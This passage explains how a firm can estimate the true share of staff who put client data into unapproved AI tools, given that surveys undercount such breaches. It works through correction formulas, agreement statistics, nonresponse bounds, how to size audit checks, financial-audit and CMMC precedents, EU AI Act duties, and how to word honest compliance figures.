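The count of 72 rule-breakers among employees who said yes has no sampling error, because the auditors checked all of them. The figure of 182 among those who said no is an estimate from a check of one in ten. That check found 18 breaches in 150 cases, which gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, so between 6.8% and 17.2% of those who said no may have broken the rule. The total is therefore 175 to 333 rule-breakers, or roughly 11% to 21% of respondents, which is more than twice the reported 5% even at the low end.

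### How many rule-breakers admit it

The bottom row of the table gives the question a sensitivity of 72 out of 254, or about 28%, and a specificity of 1,338 out of 1,346, or about 99.4%. Because the 182 is uncertain, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 41%.

A sensitivity of 28% is similar to figures researchers have found among people known to have broken a rule. For *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview, and Face-to-Face Direct Questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2000) interviewed people in the Netherlands whom the authorities had caught committing benefit fraud. Between 19% and 49% admitted it, depending on how the interviewers asked. The two forms of randomised response, which used dice or cards to hide each answer, produced the highest rates of admission.

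Van der Heijden and colleagues also list earlier Dutch studies of people already caught for tax evasion or benefit fraud. About 10% of vehicle tax evaders admitted it by telephone, and 30% of income tax evaders admitted it face to face. In a study of benefit fraud, 57% admitted it, but 87% of the people approached didn't take part. Some who denied fraud may have answered honestly, because officials counted reporting a new job late as fraud and the person who did it might not have seen it that way.

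### The correction formula

The "yes" answers come from rule-breakers who admit it and from people who kept the rule but say yes by mistake. As a share of everyone who answered:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, rearrange this to find the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

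For the firm, this is (0.05 + 0.994 − 1) / (0.283 + 0.994 − 1), or 0.044 / 0.277, which is 15.9%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. Researchers have recently begun using the formula when one AI model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in both the main sample and the smaller sample that people have checked.

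The formula's 15.9% doesn't confirm the direct count, since both come from the same table. An employer needs the formula only when it has sensitivity and specificity from one survey and answers without checks from another.

When few people report a breach, a small error in the specificity figure changes the estimate a lot. If the firm's specificity were 97% instead of 99.4%, the formula would give 7.9%. At 95% it would give zero, because mistaken admissions alone could account for all 80 "yes" answers.

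A well-known medical survey had this problem. In April 2020, 50 of 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, tested positive for coronavirus antibodies, and the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. The test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 samples known to be negative. With so few samples, its false positive rate could have been high enough to explain nearly all 50 positive results. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) allowed for that uncertainty in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* and found that the data were consistent with any infection rate from 0% to 1.8%.

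### Calculating sensitivity from the wrong group

The firm could easily overestimate the sensitivity. The auditors checked 230 people and found 90 rule-breakers, of whom 72 had said yes. Dividing 72 by 90 gives a sensitivity of 80%, which is too high because the auditors checked everyone who said yes but only one in ten of those who said no. Most of the people who concealed a breach are therefore missing from the 90.

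*Common misconceptions about validation studies* (Fox, Lash and Bodnar, 2020) explains that how researchers choose whom to check determines which figures are valid. This firm chose people by their answers, so it can directly use the share of admissions that the auditors confirmed (90%) and the share of denials that were false (12%). It has to scale the checked denials up to 1,520 before working out sensitivity or specificity.

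The formula sometimes exposes such a mistake. The same 230 people give an unscaled specificity of 94%, and entering that and the 80% into the formula gives about −1%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a free online calculator, warns that a result below zero or above one doesn't fit the accuracy figures the user entered. A result between zero and one can still be wrong.

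The formula also fails when no employee admits a breach, because a reported rate of zero can only give an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by an AI agent in which an automated judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. A firm whose staff all answer "no" therefore has to estimate its breach rate from checks alone.

### Why 88% agreement means little

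A compliance team that reports how often the answers matched the checks could make a weak survey look good. In the table, the two agree for 72 + 1,338 of 1,600 people, or 88%, but agreement would still have been 84% if all 1,600 had said no, because most people had kept the rule. The agreement rate rises as breaches become rarer, however the rule-breakers answer.

Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier for comparing two auditors, corrects for agreement by chance. If people said yes at random 5% of the time, their answers would match the truth for about 81% of staff. The observed match is about 88%, so kappa is (0.881 − 0.807) / (1 − 0.807), or 0.38. A widely used scale rates this as "fair". McHugh, in a guide to rater agreement for health researchers, considers the scale too lenient and calls anything below 0.60 inadequate.

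Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show that kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all cases fall in one category. Suppose staff answered the firm's question just as accurately, but only one person in 1,000 had broken the rule. Agreement would rise to 99%, but kappa would drop to 0.08. A change in kappa from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in how common the breach is.

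Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which is steadier in such cases. It would be a poor choice here, because it comes to 0.87 for a survey that missed nearly three-quarters of the rule-breakers. They also describe an older suggestion that is more useful, which is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. For this firm, agreement is 43% on "yes" and 93% on "no", and the "yes" figure shows where the survey fails. Kappa is still worth reporting as a warning, but it can't correct a rate, because it counts a concealed breach and a mistaken admission as the same kind of error.

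### Checks that miss breaches

The estimate also assumes that the auditors were right. They are most likely to miss the breaches that matter here, since client data typed into a chatbot on an employee's phone may leave no trace at work. If the checks missed a fifth of the breaches among people who said no, the true share of rule-breakers in that group is 15% rather than 12%. The number of hidden rule-breakers then rises from 182 to 228, the estimate rises from 15.9% to 18.8%, and the question's sensitivity falls to 24%.

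Dividing 0.12 by 0.8 applies the correction formula to the auditors, assuming perfect specificity. If they wrongly found a breach for 2% of the people who had kept the rule, the formula would give 12.8% instead of 15%, and the overall estimate would drop back to 16.7%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers this situation, which is common in medicine because often no test is certain to be right.

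The firm can estimate how much its auditors miss by planting known breaches among the cases they check. It can't plant a breach on an employee's private phone, so it should report 15.9% as what the checks could find and the higher figure as a reasonable possibility.

### The 400 who did not answer

So far the 15.9% describes only the 1,600 people who replied. The firm knows nothing about the other 400, so anywhere from none to all of them could have broken the rule.

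*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) turns those extremes into a range for election polls. The lowest possible rate is the rate among respondents multiplied by the response rate, here 0.159 × 0.8, or 12.7%. The highest adds everyone who didn't respond, giving 32.7%. The width of the range always equals the share who didn't respond, so a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. Adding the uncertainty from the sampled checks widens the range to between 9% and 37%.

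*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to 1954, when Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a cautious treatment of missing survey answers, and says Manski began the formal analysis in 1989. Pollsters still mostly report sampling error alone. Dominitz and Manski use a 2024 presidential poll by *The New York Times* and Siena College as an example. It had 1,532 respondents and a published margin of error of 2.8 points. Only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach had answered, and on Dominitz and Manski's formula the margin would be about 49 points.

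That range comes from assuming nothing about the people who didn't answer, which is too pessimistic for most polls and probably for the firm. Dominitz and Manski also show how partial knowledge narrows the range. If the firm had reason to believe that the 400 broke the rule at between half and twice the rate of everybody else, the range would be 14.3% to 19.1%. But "half" and "twice" would be guesses, and a compliance team can choose guesses that give the result it wants.

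Unlike a pollster, an employer can check people who never answered. Suppose auditors examine a random 50 of the 400 who didn't answer and find that ten broke the rules. That suggests 80 rule-breakers among the 400 and 334 among all 2,000 employees, or 16.7%, with a range of about 12% to 21%. The 50 checks replace the 20-point gap left by the missing answers with an ordinary margin of error.

### How many checks are enough

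To halve the margin of error, the firm would have to check about 600 of the people who said no instead of 150, which would narrow the estimate to between roughly 13% and 18%. If the firm only wants to know what these particular people did last quarter, checking about 460 would be enough, because 600 is a large part of 1,520.

Collecting more answers instead wouldn't help. With 160,000 replies and the same 150 checks, the range would still be about 11% to 21%. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* describes a similar case using Chinese data. The researchers wanted a margin of 2 points, but too few people had taken both the questionnaire and the better test, so the margin couldn't fall below 2.9 points however many people they invited. Checking 2,500 people without depression made the target reachable with 83,583 invitations, and checking 5,000 reduced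 that to 15,705.

The firm could also have cut the margin from 4.9 points to 4.2 with the same 230 checks by examining 20 of the 80 people who said yes and 210 of those who said no. For software that identifies diseases from health records, *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* instead recommends checking extra patients whom the software flagged. If 2% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten of them, too few to measure sensitivity well. That advice suits software that flags most of the true cases, 90% in the paper's example. At this firm, most of the rule-breakers said no, so most of the checks should go to people who gave that answer. The firm still needs to check some people who said yes, because otherwise it could not estimate specificity.

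If a breach is rare, 150 checks may find no cases. Even then, the rate among people who said no could be as high as 2%, or about 30 people here.

### Carrying a correction over to another quarter

Checking people is slow, so the firm will be tempted to check once and reuse the sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that in the next quarter it publicly disciplines an employee for leaking client data, and the share of rule-breakers who admit it falls from 28% to 17%, while the number of rule-breakers stays the same. The reported rate is then 0.159 × 0.17 + 0.841 × 0.006, or 3.2%, and the board sees an apparent fall in breaches of more than a third.

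Applying last quarter's correction makes this worse. It turns 3.2% into 9.4%, so the true rate appears to have dropped by 41% when it has stayed at 15.9%. The figure also looks more trustworthy because it has been corrected.

The answers alone can't show whether conduct improved or people became more guarded. Reusing the other two percentages (90% of admissions confirmed and 12% of denials found false) gives an estimate of 14.5%, which is nearly right if people became more guarded but much too high if conduct improved.

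Fresh checks avoid the problem. After the disciplinary case, about 51 people would say yes, and the auditors would confirm about 43 of them. Among 150 people who said no, the auditors would find about 20 breaches instead of 18. That difference is too small to detect with any confidence, so a small recheck is a weak test of whether the old sensitivity still holds. But scaling up the new checks in the usual way again gives an estimate of about 254 rule-breakers. The firm should therefore use the new checks to make a new estimate rather than to justify keeping the old correction.

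An organization that can't afford new checks in a given quarter can defensibly reuse its earlier correction if the wording, recall period, degree of anonymity and staff are unchanged, and nothing has made admitting a breach riskier or safer. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, which discusses errors in medical records, describes this kind of borrowing as plausible when the checked people are a random sample of the same study population, and as a larger concern when they come from outside it.

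Corrections borrowed from published research are weaker still. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who were allowed to use AI reported nearly as much use as their account logs showed. A firm that assumed its staff were equally frank about leaking client data would make almost no correction to their answers. Employees already caught misusing AI are also a poor guide to everyone else. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) describes the same problem with antibody tests, which researchers may have tried out mainly on hospital patients with severe illness.

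### Carrying a correction over to another team

Comparing teams is riskier than following one group over time. Suppose 14% of a sales team and 18% of a legal team broke the rule. Of those rule-breakers, 35% in sales admit it, compared with 20% in legal. The reported rates are 5.4% for sales and 4.1% for legal. Applying the firm-wide correction gives estimates of 17.4% and 12.6%, so sales looks clearly worse even though a smaller share of its staff broke the rule.

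This happens because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect question and 0 for a useless one. For the firm's question it is 0.28, so the correction multiplies any difference in reported rates by about 3.6, including differences that arise only because some employees answer more candidly than others.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same effect when one AI model grades the work of two others. In simulations where the index was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, using the same correction for both gave worse comparisons than using none. On real biology exam questions, a shared correction ranked the worse model above the better one with apparent confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the index separately for each model before sharing anything between them.

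An employer therefore has to check people in every team it wants to compare. It can then estimate each team's rate directly and has little reason to apply one correction to all of them. With 150 checks across the whole firm, most teams would have too few for a useful figure, so it would be more honest to publish only the firm-wide rate.

If each quarter the firm checks a different 150 people who said no and makes a separate estimate, the average of the four estimates has about half the margin of error of any one of them. That average is valid for the year as a whole even if staff became more or less candid during it.

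## Deciding what the evidence can support

An estimate that between 11% and 21% of respondents broke a rule can support some decisions but not others. A director deciding whether to buy everybody an approved AI tool can act on it, since even 11% is a lot of people. A client about to hand over medical records may want a narrower range. A manager cannot use it to tell whether a particular employee broke the rule.

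The table sets four kinds of evidence against the four claims that a figure in a board paper may support.

| Claim | Survey alone | Survey with a checked sample | Logs | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level: "16% of staff broke the rule last quarter" | Gives a minimum, if few people confess by mistake | Enough, with a range | Enough for the approved tool only | Enough for breaches that leave evidence, if the sample is random |
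| Change: "Breaches fell by a third" | Enough only if the wording, the period, anonymity and the risk of admitting a breach all stayed the same | Enough, with new checks each time | Enough for the approved tool, if detection rules stayed the same and use didn't move elsewhere | Enough for large changes |
| Difference: "Sales is worse than legal" | Not enough | Enough if every team has its own checks | Enough for the approved tool, after allowing for how much each team uses it | Enough only with a large sample from each team |
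| One person: "She kept the rule" | Not enough | Not enough, and using it would break the promise of confidentiality | Can show a breach but can't rule one out | Covers only the work the auditors examined |

A survey alone is much better at showing that a problem exists than at showing that it doesn't. Suppose a board has agreed to buy an approved AI tool if more than 3% of staff are putting client data into unapproved ones. If a survey finds 5%, the board can buy the tool without further checks, unless many people reported doing this by mistake. A result of 2% wouldn't show that the true rate is below the threshold, because some staff may not have admitted to it.

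Claims about change need more checks than claims about level. In the worked example, the estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the difference between two such estimates has a margin of about seven (4.9 × √2). Quarterly checks of that size could confirm a fall from 16% to 8% but not one from 16% to 12%. Averaging four quarters and comparing one year with the next cuts the margin on the difference to about 3.5 points, which is small enough to confirm the smaller fall.

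Comparing teams requires checking even more people. To have an 80% chance of telling a team with a 20% breach rate from one with a 10% rate, auditors would have to check about 200 people in each. Few teams are that large, so the practical choice is either to check everyone in both teams or not to compare them.

Even an admission is weak evidence about one person. In the worked example, eight of the 80 people who admitted breaking the rule had actually kept it. An employer who disciplined all 80 would punish those eight for misreading a question and leave alone the much larger group who had lied or forgotten. To act against somebody, an employer needs evidence about that person, such as a log entry that a reviewer has read and the employee has had a chance to explain.

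### How auditors treat a person's word

Financial auditors have been weighing people's accounts against records for far longer than AI compliance teams have. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, covers how auditors test controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second person approving each payment. Under the standard, an auditor can't conclude that a control works from "inquiry" alone, meaning only from asking the company's staff.

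The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US public company auditors, advises them that a sign-off on a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. It tells them to look instead at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate discrepancies, and at what the reviewer concluded. For AI output, a list of the citations a manager opened and the two she removed would be much stronger evidence of an effective review than her initials on the report.

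In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists "only performing inquiries" among the ways auditors have fallen short on fraud risks, where the person answering has most reason to lie.

Auditors also treat the alternatives to employee reports with caution. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, the original version of AS 1105, warns that watching someone carry out a procedure gives evidence only about that moment, and that people may behave differently when watched. It also says that the reliability of a company's internal records depends on the controls over producing them. A usage log is therefore weaker evidence if the department being assessed can edit it or change its detection rules.

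Signed statements are still useful. ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written representations, requires auditors to obtain them from management, although they are not sufficient evidence on their own. A signed statement records who is responsible, and a refusal to sign is informative. Employees' attestations of safe AI use can be useful in the same two ways.

These standards govern financial audits, and no law extends them to staff surveys about chatbots. But a client's auditors will probably judge a supplier's AI figures in the same way, and they are unlikely to accept a figure based on inquiry alone.

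### Self-assessment by US defence contractors

The Pentagon has spent years trying to move from self-assessment by companies to outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers contractors that handle sensitive government information. Many of them score themselves against 110 security requirements, with a maximum score of 110. Private assessors would have started checking many of these companies in the second phase, due to begin on 10 November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Pentagon expected 35% of its contractors to need an outside assessment for the middle level of certification and only 2% to qualify for it by assessing themselves.

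On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and kept the first, which relies on self-assessment. Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, reports that officials blamed the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a government estimate that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. Contractors' complaints were more mixed. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security company Hive Systems, says many pointed to software licences, specialised systems and documentation. These are largely costs of meeting the requirements rather than of proving compliance.

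Outside assessments had not resumed by the end of October. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the task force had discussed a narrower restart but had not approved one. In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and evaluations by its own staff, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time.

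The self-assessed scores show why a reader should be cautious. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that security was improving quickly.

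Poireault links the doubts to the suspension, but the contractors answered the survey in May, two months earlier. They were then expecting outside assessors in November, which may have made them check their own numbers more carefully, though the survey can't confirm this. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and benefits when contractors doubt their own compliance.

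The parallel with staff surveys is loose, because the contractors were reporting on their companies rather than their own conduct. Still, the case suggests there is a middle option between trusting everybody and sending an assessor to everybody. Checking a small random sample of contractors would have cost far less than assessing them all, and would have given the department an estimate of how far off the self-assessed scores were.

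### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in organisations. An organisation that follows it decides what to measure, chooses methods that give valid results, keeps the evidence, and runs internal audits at planned intervals with impartial auditors. The standard doesn't require logs, and it allows a compliance team to use a staff survey as one of its measures, but an auditor could fairly ask how the team knows the answers are valid.

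Outside bodies can audit an organisation and certify it against the standard. The certificate covers the management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews, not whether a given employee removed a client's name from a prompt. It may also cover only part of a company, so a client should check that its scope includes the team doing the client's work.

The EU's AI Act places two main sets of duties on organisations that use AI, and lawmakers changed their content and timing in July 2026. Article 4, which applies to nearly every organisation that uses AI at work, used to require organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support staff in developing that understanding, and explicitly exempts organisations from guaranteeing any particular level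 in any individual. A survey like Verì's, which found that most staff don't know the rules, therefore doesn't prove a breach, but it is good evidence of what training to offer, and ignoring it would be hard to defend.

Article 26 is stricter but covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot used for drafting emails usually falls outside it. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties, which include following the instructions for use, having competent people oversee the system, monitoring how it works, keeping its logs for at least six months and informing the workers concerned. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 26 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

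Staff answers could contribute to some of this, for example by showing whether the people overseeing a system feel able to overrule it, but they can't replace the records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that proof of oversight requires more than an organisation chart: a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. Organisations must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, so a company whose supplier holds the logs may have less evidence than it assumes.

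Giving a regulator an inflated figure can lead to a fine. The EU AI Act penalizes incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in reply to an authority's request, and the European Union extended this to requests from its AI Office. A company that tells a regulator "95% of staff use AI safely" should be able to show how it got that figure.

### The case for giving self-reports real weight

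Auditors are suspicious of inquiry because most of what matters in their field leaves a record. AI use on personal phones leaves no record that the employer can see, so employees' reports, though imperfect, are usually the only evidence available.

Employees can also give reasons that a log doesn't record. A log may show that a paralegal uploaded a contract to an unapproved tool. If she explains that the approved tool couldn't open the client's file format, the employer knows to fix the tool rather than retrain her. Employees will also admit that they don't understand a rule, as most of Verì's colleagues did.

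Near misses may be the best reason to ask employees about their AI use. If an analyst catches a court case that AI invented just before her report goes out, she has broken no rule and the report contains no error for an auditor to find, so only she knows about the near miss. NASA has collected such accounts from aviation for decades through a confidential scheme, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports reveal many hazards, but NASA warns against using them to calculate how often anything happens, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

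Surveys are also cheap, and they intrude far less than reading prompts, which the law restricts in many places.

An employee's answer should get more weight when it goes against her own interest. Someone who admits a breach gains nothing by it, and auditors confirmed 90% of the admissions in the worked example. American courts reason similarly when they make an exception to the hearsay rule for statements against the speaker's interest. This reasoning doesn't apply when the employer welcomes the behavior being reported, as when an employee at a company that rewards AI use says she uses it every day.

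### The case for testing them

Everything above concerns what people will volunteer, but a compliance rate depends on the people who deny breaking the rules, which is easy to do. In the worked example, the firm's survey identified fewer than three in ten of the rule-breakers. Almost all the hospital staff who clicked on a fake phishing email had said they intended to follow the security policy. Hundreds of conference reviewers broke a ban on AI that they had accepted, even though their own papers were at stake.

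The case against relying on self-reports is strongest when an answer affects pay, discipline or a contract. Suppose a company gives department heads a bonus if at least 90% of their staff report following the AI policy, and each department has 100 people. In the first department, 20 people have broken the policy and 12 admit it, so the reported rate is 88%. In the second, 30 have broken it and 6 admit it, so the rate is 94%. The second department head gets the bonus even though more of their staff broke the policy, because those staff were less honest. The following year, the first department head may remind staff that the bonus depends on the survey, which could make them less willing to admit violations.

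Asking employees only to promise that they will use AI safely also makes it easier for the organisation to stop checking whether they do. A company that receives 2,000 signed forms each January can show them to a client, and its managers have little reason to pay for an audit that could discredit the forms.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because self-reports are useful for finding problems but are poor evidence that there are none. An employer can therefore take every admission and explanation seriously while refusing to publish a compliance rate that nobody has checked.

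### How consequences change the answers

Punishing an admission and punishing a false denial have opposite effects. Suppose admitting a breach costs an employee a £500 bonus, and being caught in a false denial costs her £5,000 in lost promotion. Someone who weighed only the money would tell the truth if the chance of being caught were above 10%:

cost of admitting < chance of being caught × cost of a false denial

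In the worked example, auditors checked 150 of the 1,520 people who said no, just under 10%. If they spotted 80% of breaches, a liar's chance of being caught would be about 8%. Lying would cost £400 on average, less than the £500 cost of admitting a breach. Doubling the checks would make lying cost more than admitting a breach. Cutting the cost of admitting a breach to half an hour of training would do the same, and would be much cheaper than doubling the checks.

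Few people make this calculation, and fear or embarrassment may matter more than money. Still, the evidence is consistent with people hiding more when disclosure could bring a greater penalty. Vietnamese students hid past cheating, which could get them expelled, far more than they hid plans to cheat. The NeurIPS organisers applied the same idea when they treated authors who had disclosed AI use more leniently than authors with the same detector scores who hadn't.

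Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that defence contractors also still face enforcement risk despite the suspension. FutureFeed's *DOW CMMC RFI Response Builder* notes that the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, still covers what contractors claim about their cybersecurity and has whistleblower provisions. An employee who knows a contractor's score is false can therefore report it, which makes the contractor more likely to be caught even without an assessor.

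Threatening staff with penalties for false reports doesn't help them remember what they did, and it punishes people who misunderstood the question along with those who lied. An employer is better off using a confidential survey with no consequences to measure behaviour, and a separate named attestation, with consequences for knowingly false statements, to establish who is responsible. Once managers act on a survey answer, staff will treat the survey as an attestation.

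### Rewriting "95% of staff use AI safely"

In the worked example 5% of respondents said they had put client data into an unapproved tool. A hurried compliance team could turn the other 95% into "95% of staff use AI safely". An honest version, with invented dates, would be:

In April, 1,600 staff (80%) answered our survey, and 5% of them said they had put client data into an unapproved AI tool between January and March. Checks on 230 respondents put the real figure at about 16% (range 11–21%). We don't know the rate among the 400 staff who didn't answer, or how many breaches on personal phones the checks missed.

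The sentence names only one act because the survey didn't ask about checking output or disclosing AI help, and "safely" would cover those too. It gives the share who admitted a breach because admissions are better evidence than denials. It uses "said" for answers and "checks put" for findings so that readers don't confuse the two. The estimate is "about 16%" because a decimal place would suggest more precision than a ten-point range allows.

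Someone will shorten the sentence for a slide, so the compliance team should write the short version itself: "About one in six respondents put client data into an unapproved AI tool last quarter (range 11–21%)."

Other kinds of evidence need their own wording:

- For a survey nobody has checked: "5% of the 1,600 staff who answered said they had done this. We haven't checked the answers, and the real figure is probably higher."
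- For an attestation: "1,980 of 2,000 staff ticked a box saying they follow the AI policy. We haven't tested whether they do."
- For a log: "In March, 40 of the 500 people who used our approved assistant uploaded a client document to it. The log doesn't cover other tools."
- For an audit: "Two auditors examined 100 reports drawn at random from those we sent in March. In 11 of them, a cited source didn't exist or didn't support the text (range 6–19%)."

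### Warning signs in somebody else's report

A client or regulator who receives such a figure should first ask for the questionnaire, because many problems are visible in the wording alone. Other signs that a figure may not support its claim:

- The report gives a percentage of "staff" or "users" without saying how many people that is or how many were invited to answer.
- Compliance is 99% or 100%. Either the question was one that nobody would answer no to, or a lot depended on the answer.
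- The figure is "verified", but the report doesn't say what was verified. Sometimes somebody has only confirmed that every form came back.
- An audit found no breaches in a small sample. Finding none in 30 documents is compatible with a breach rate of almost 10%.
- The report defends the survey by how often answers matched the checks and leaves out how many rule-breakers admitted it.
- Breaches fell sharply just after a disciplinary case, a change to the form or a new block on AI websites.
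- The people who collected the answers, or chose who would answer, had a bonus or a contract riding on the result.
- A certificate stands in for data, and its scope leaves out the office or service that the client is buying.
- No sentence anywhere mentions personal devices.

One of these signs alone is a reason to ask the supplier a question, but not to reject the report. A supplier that did the work properly can usually answer within a day, because it had to know the response rate and the number of checks to produce the figure.
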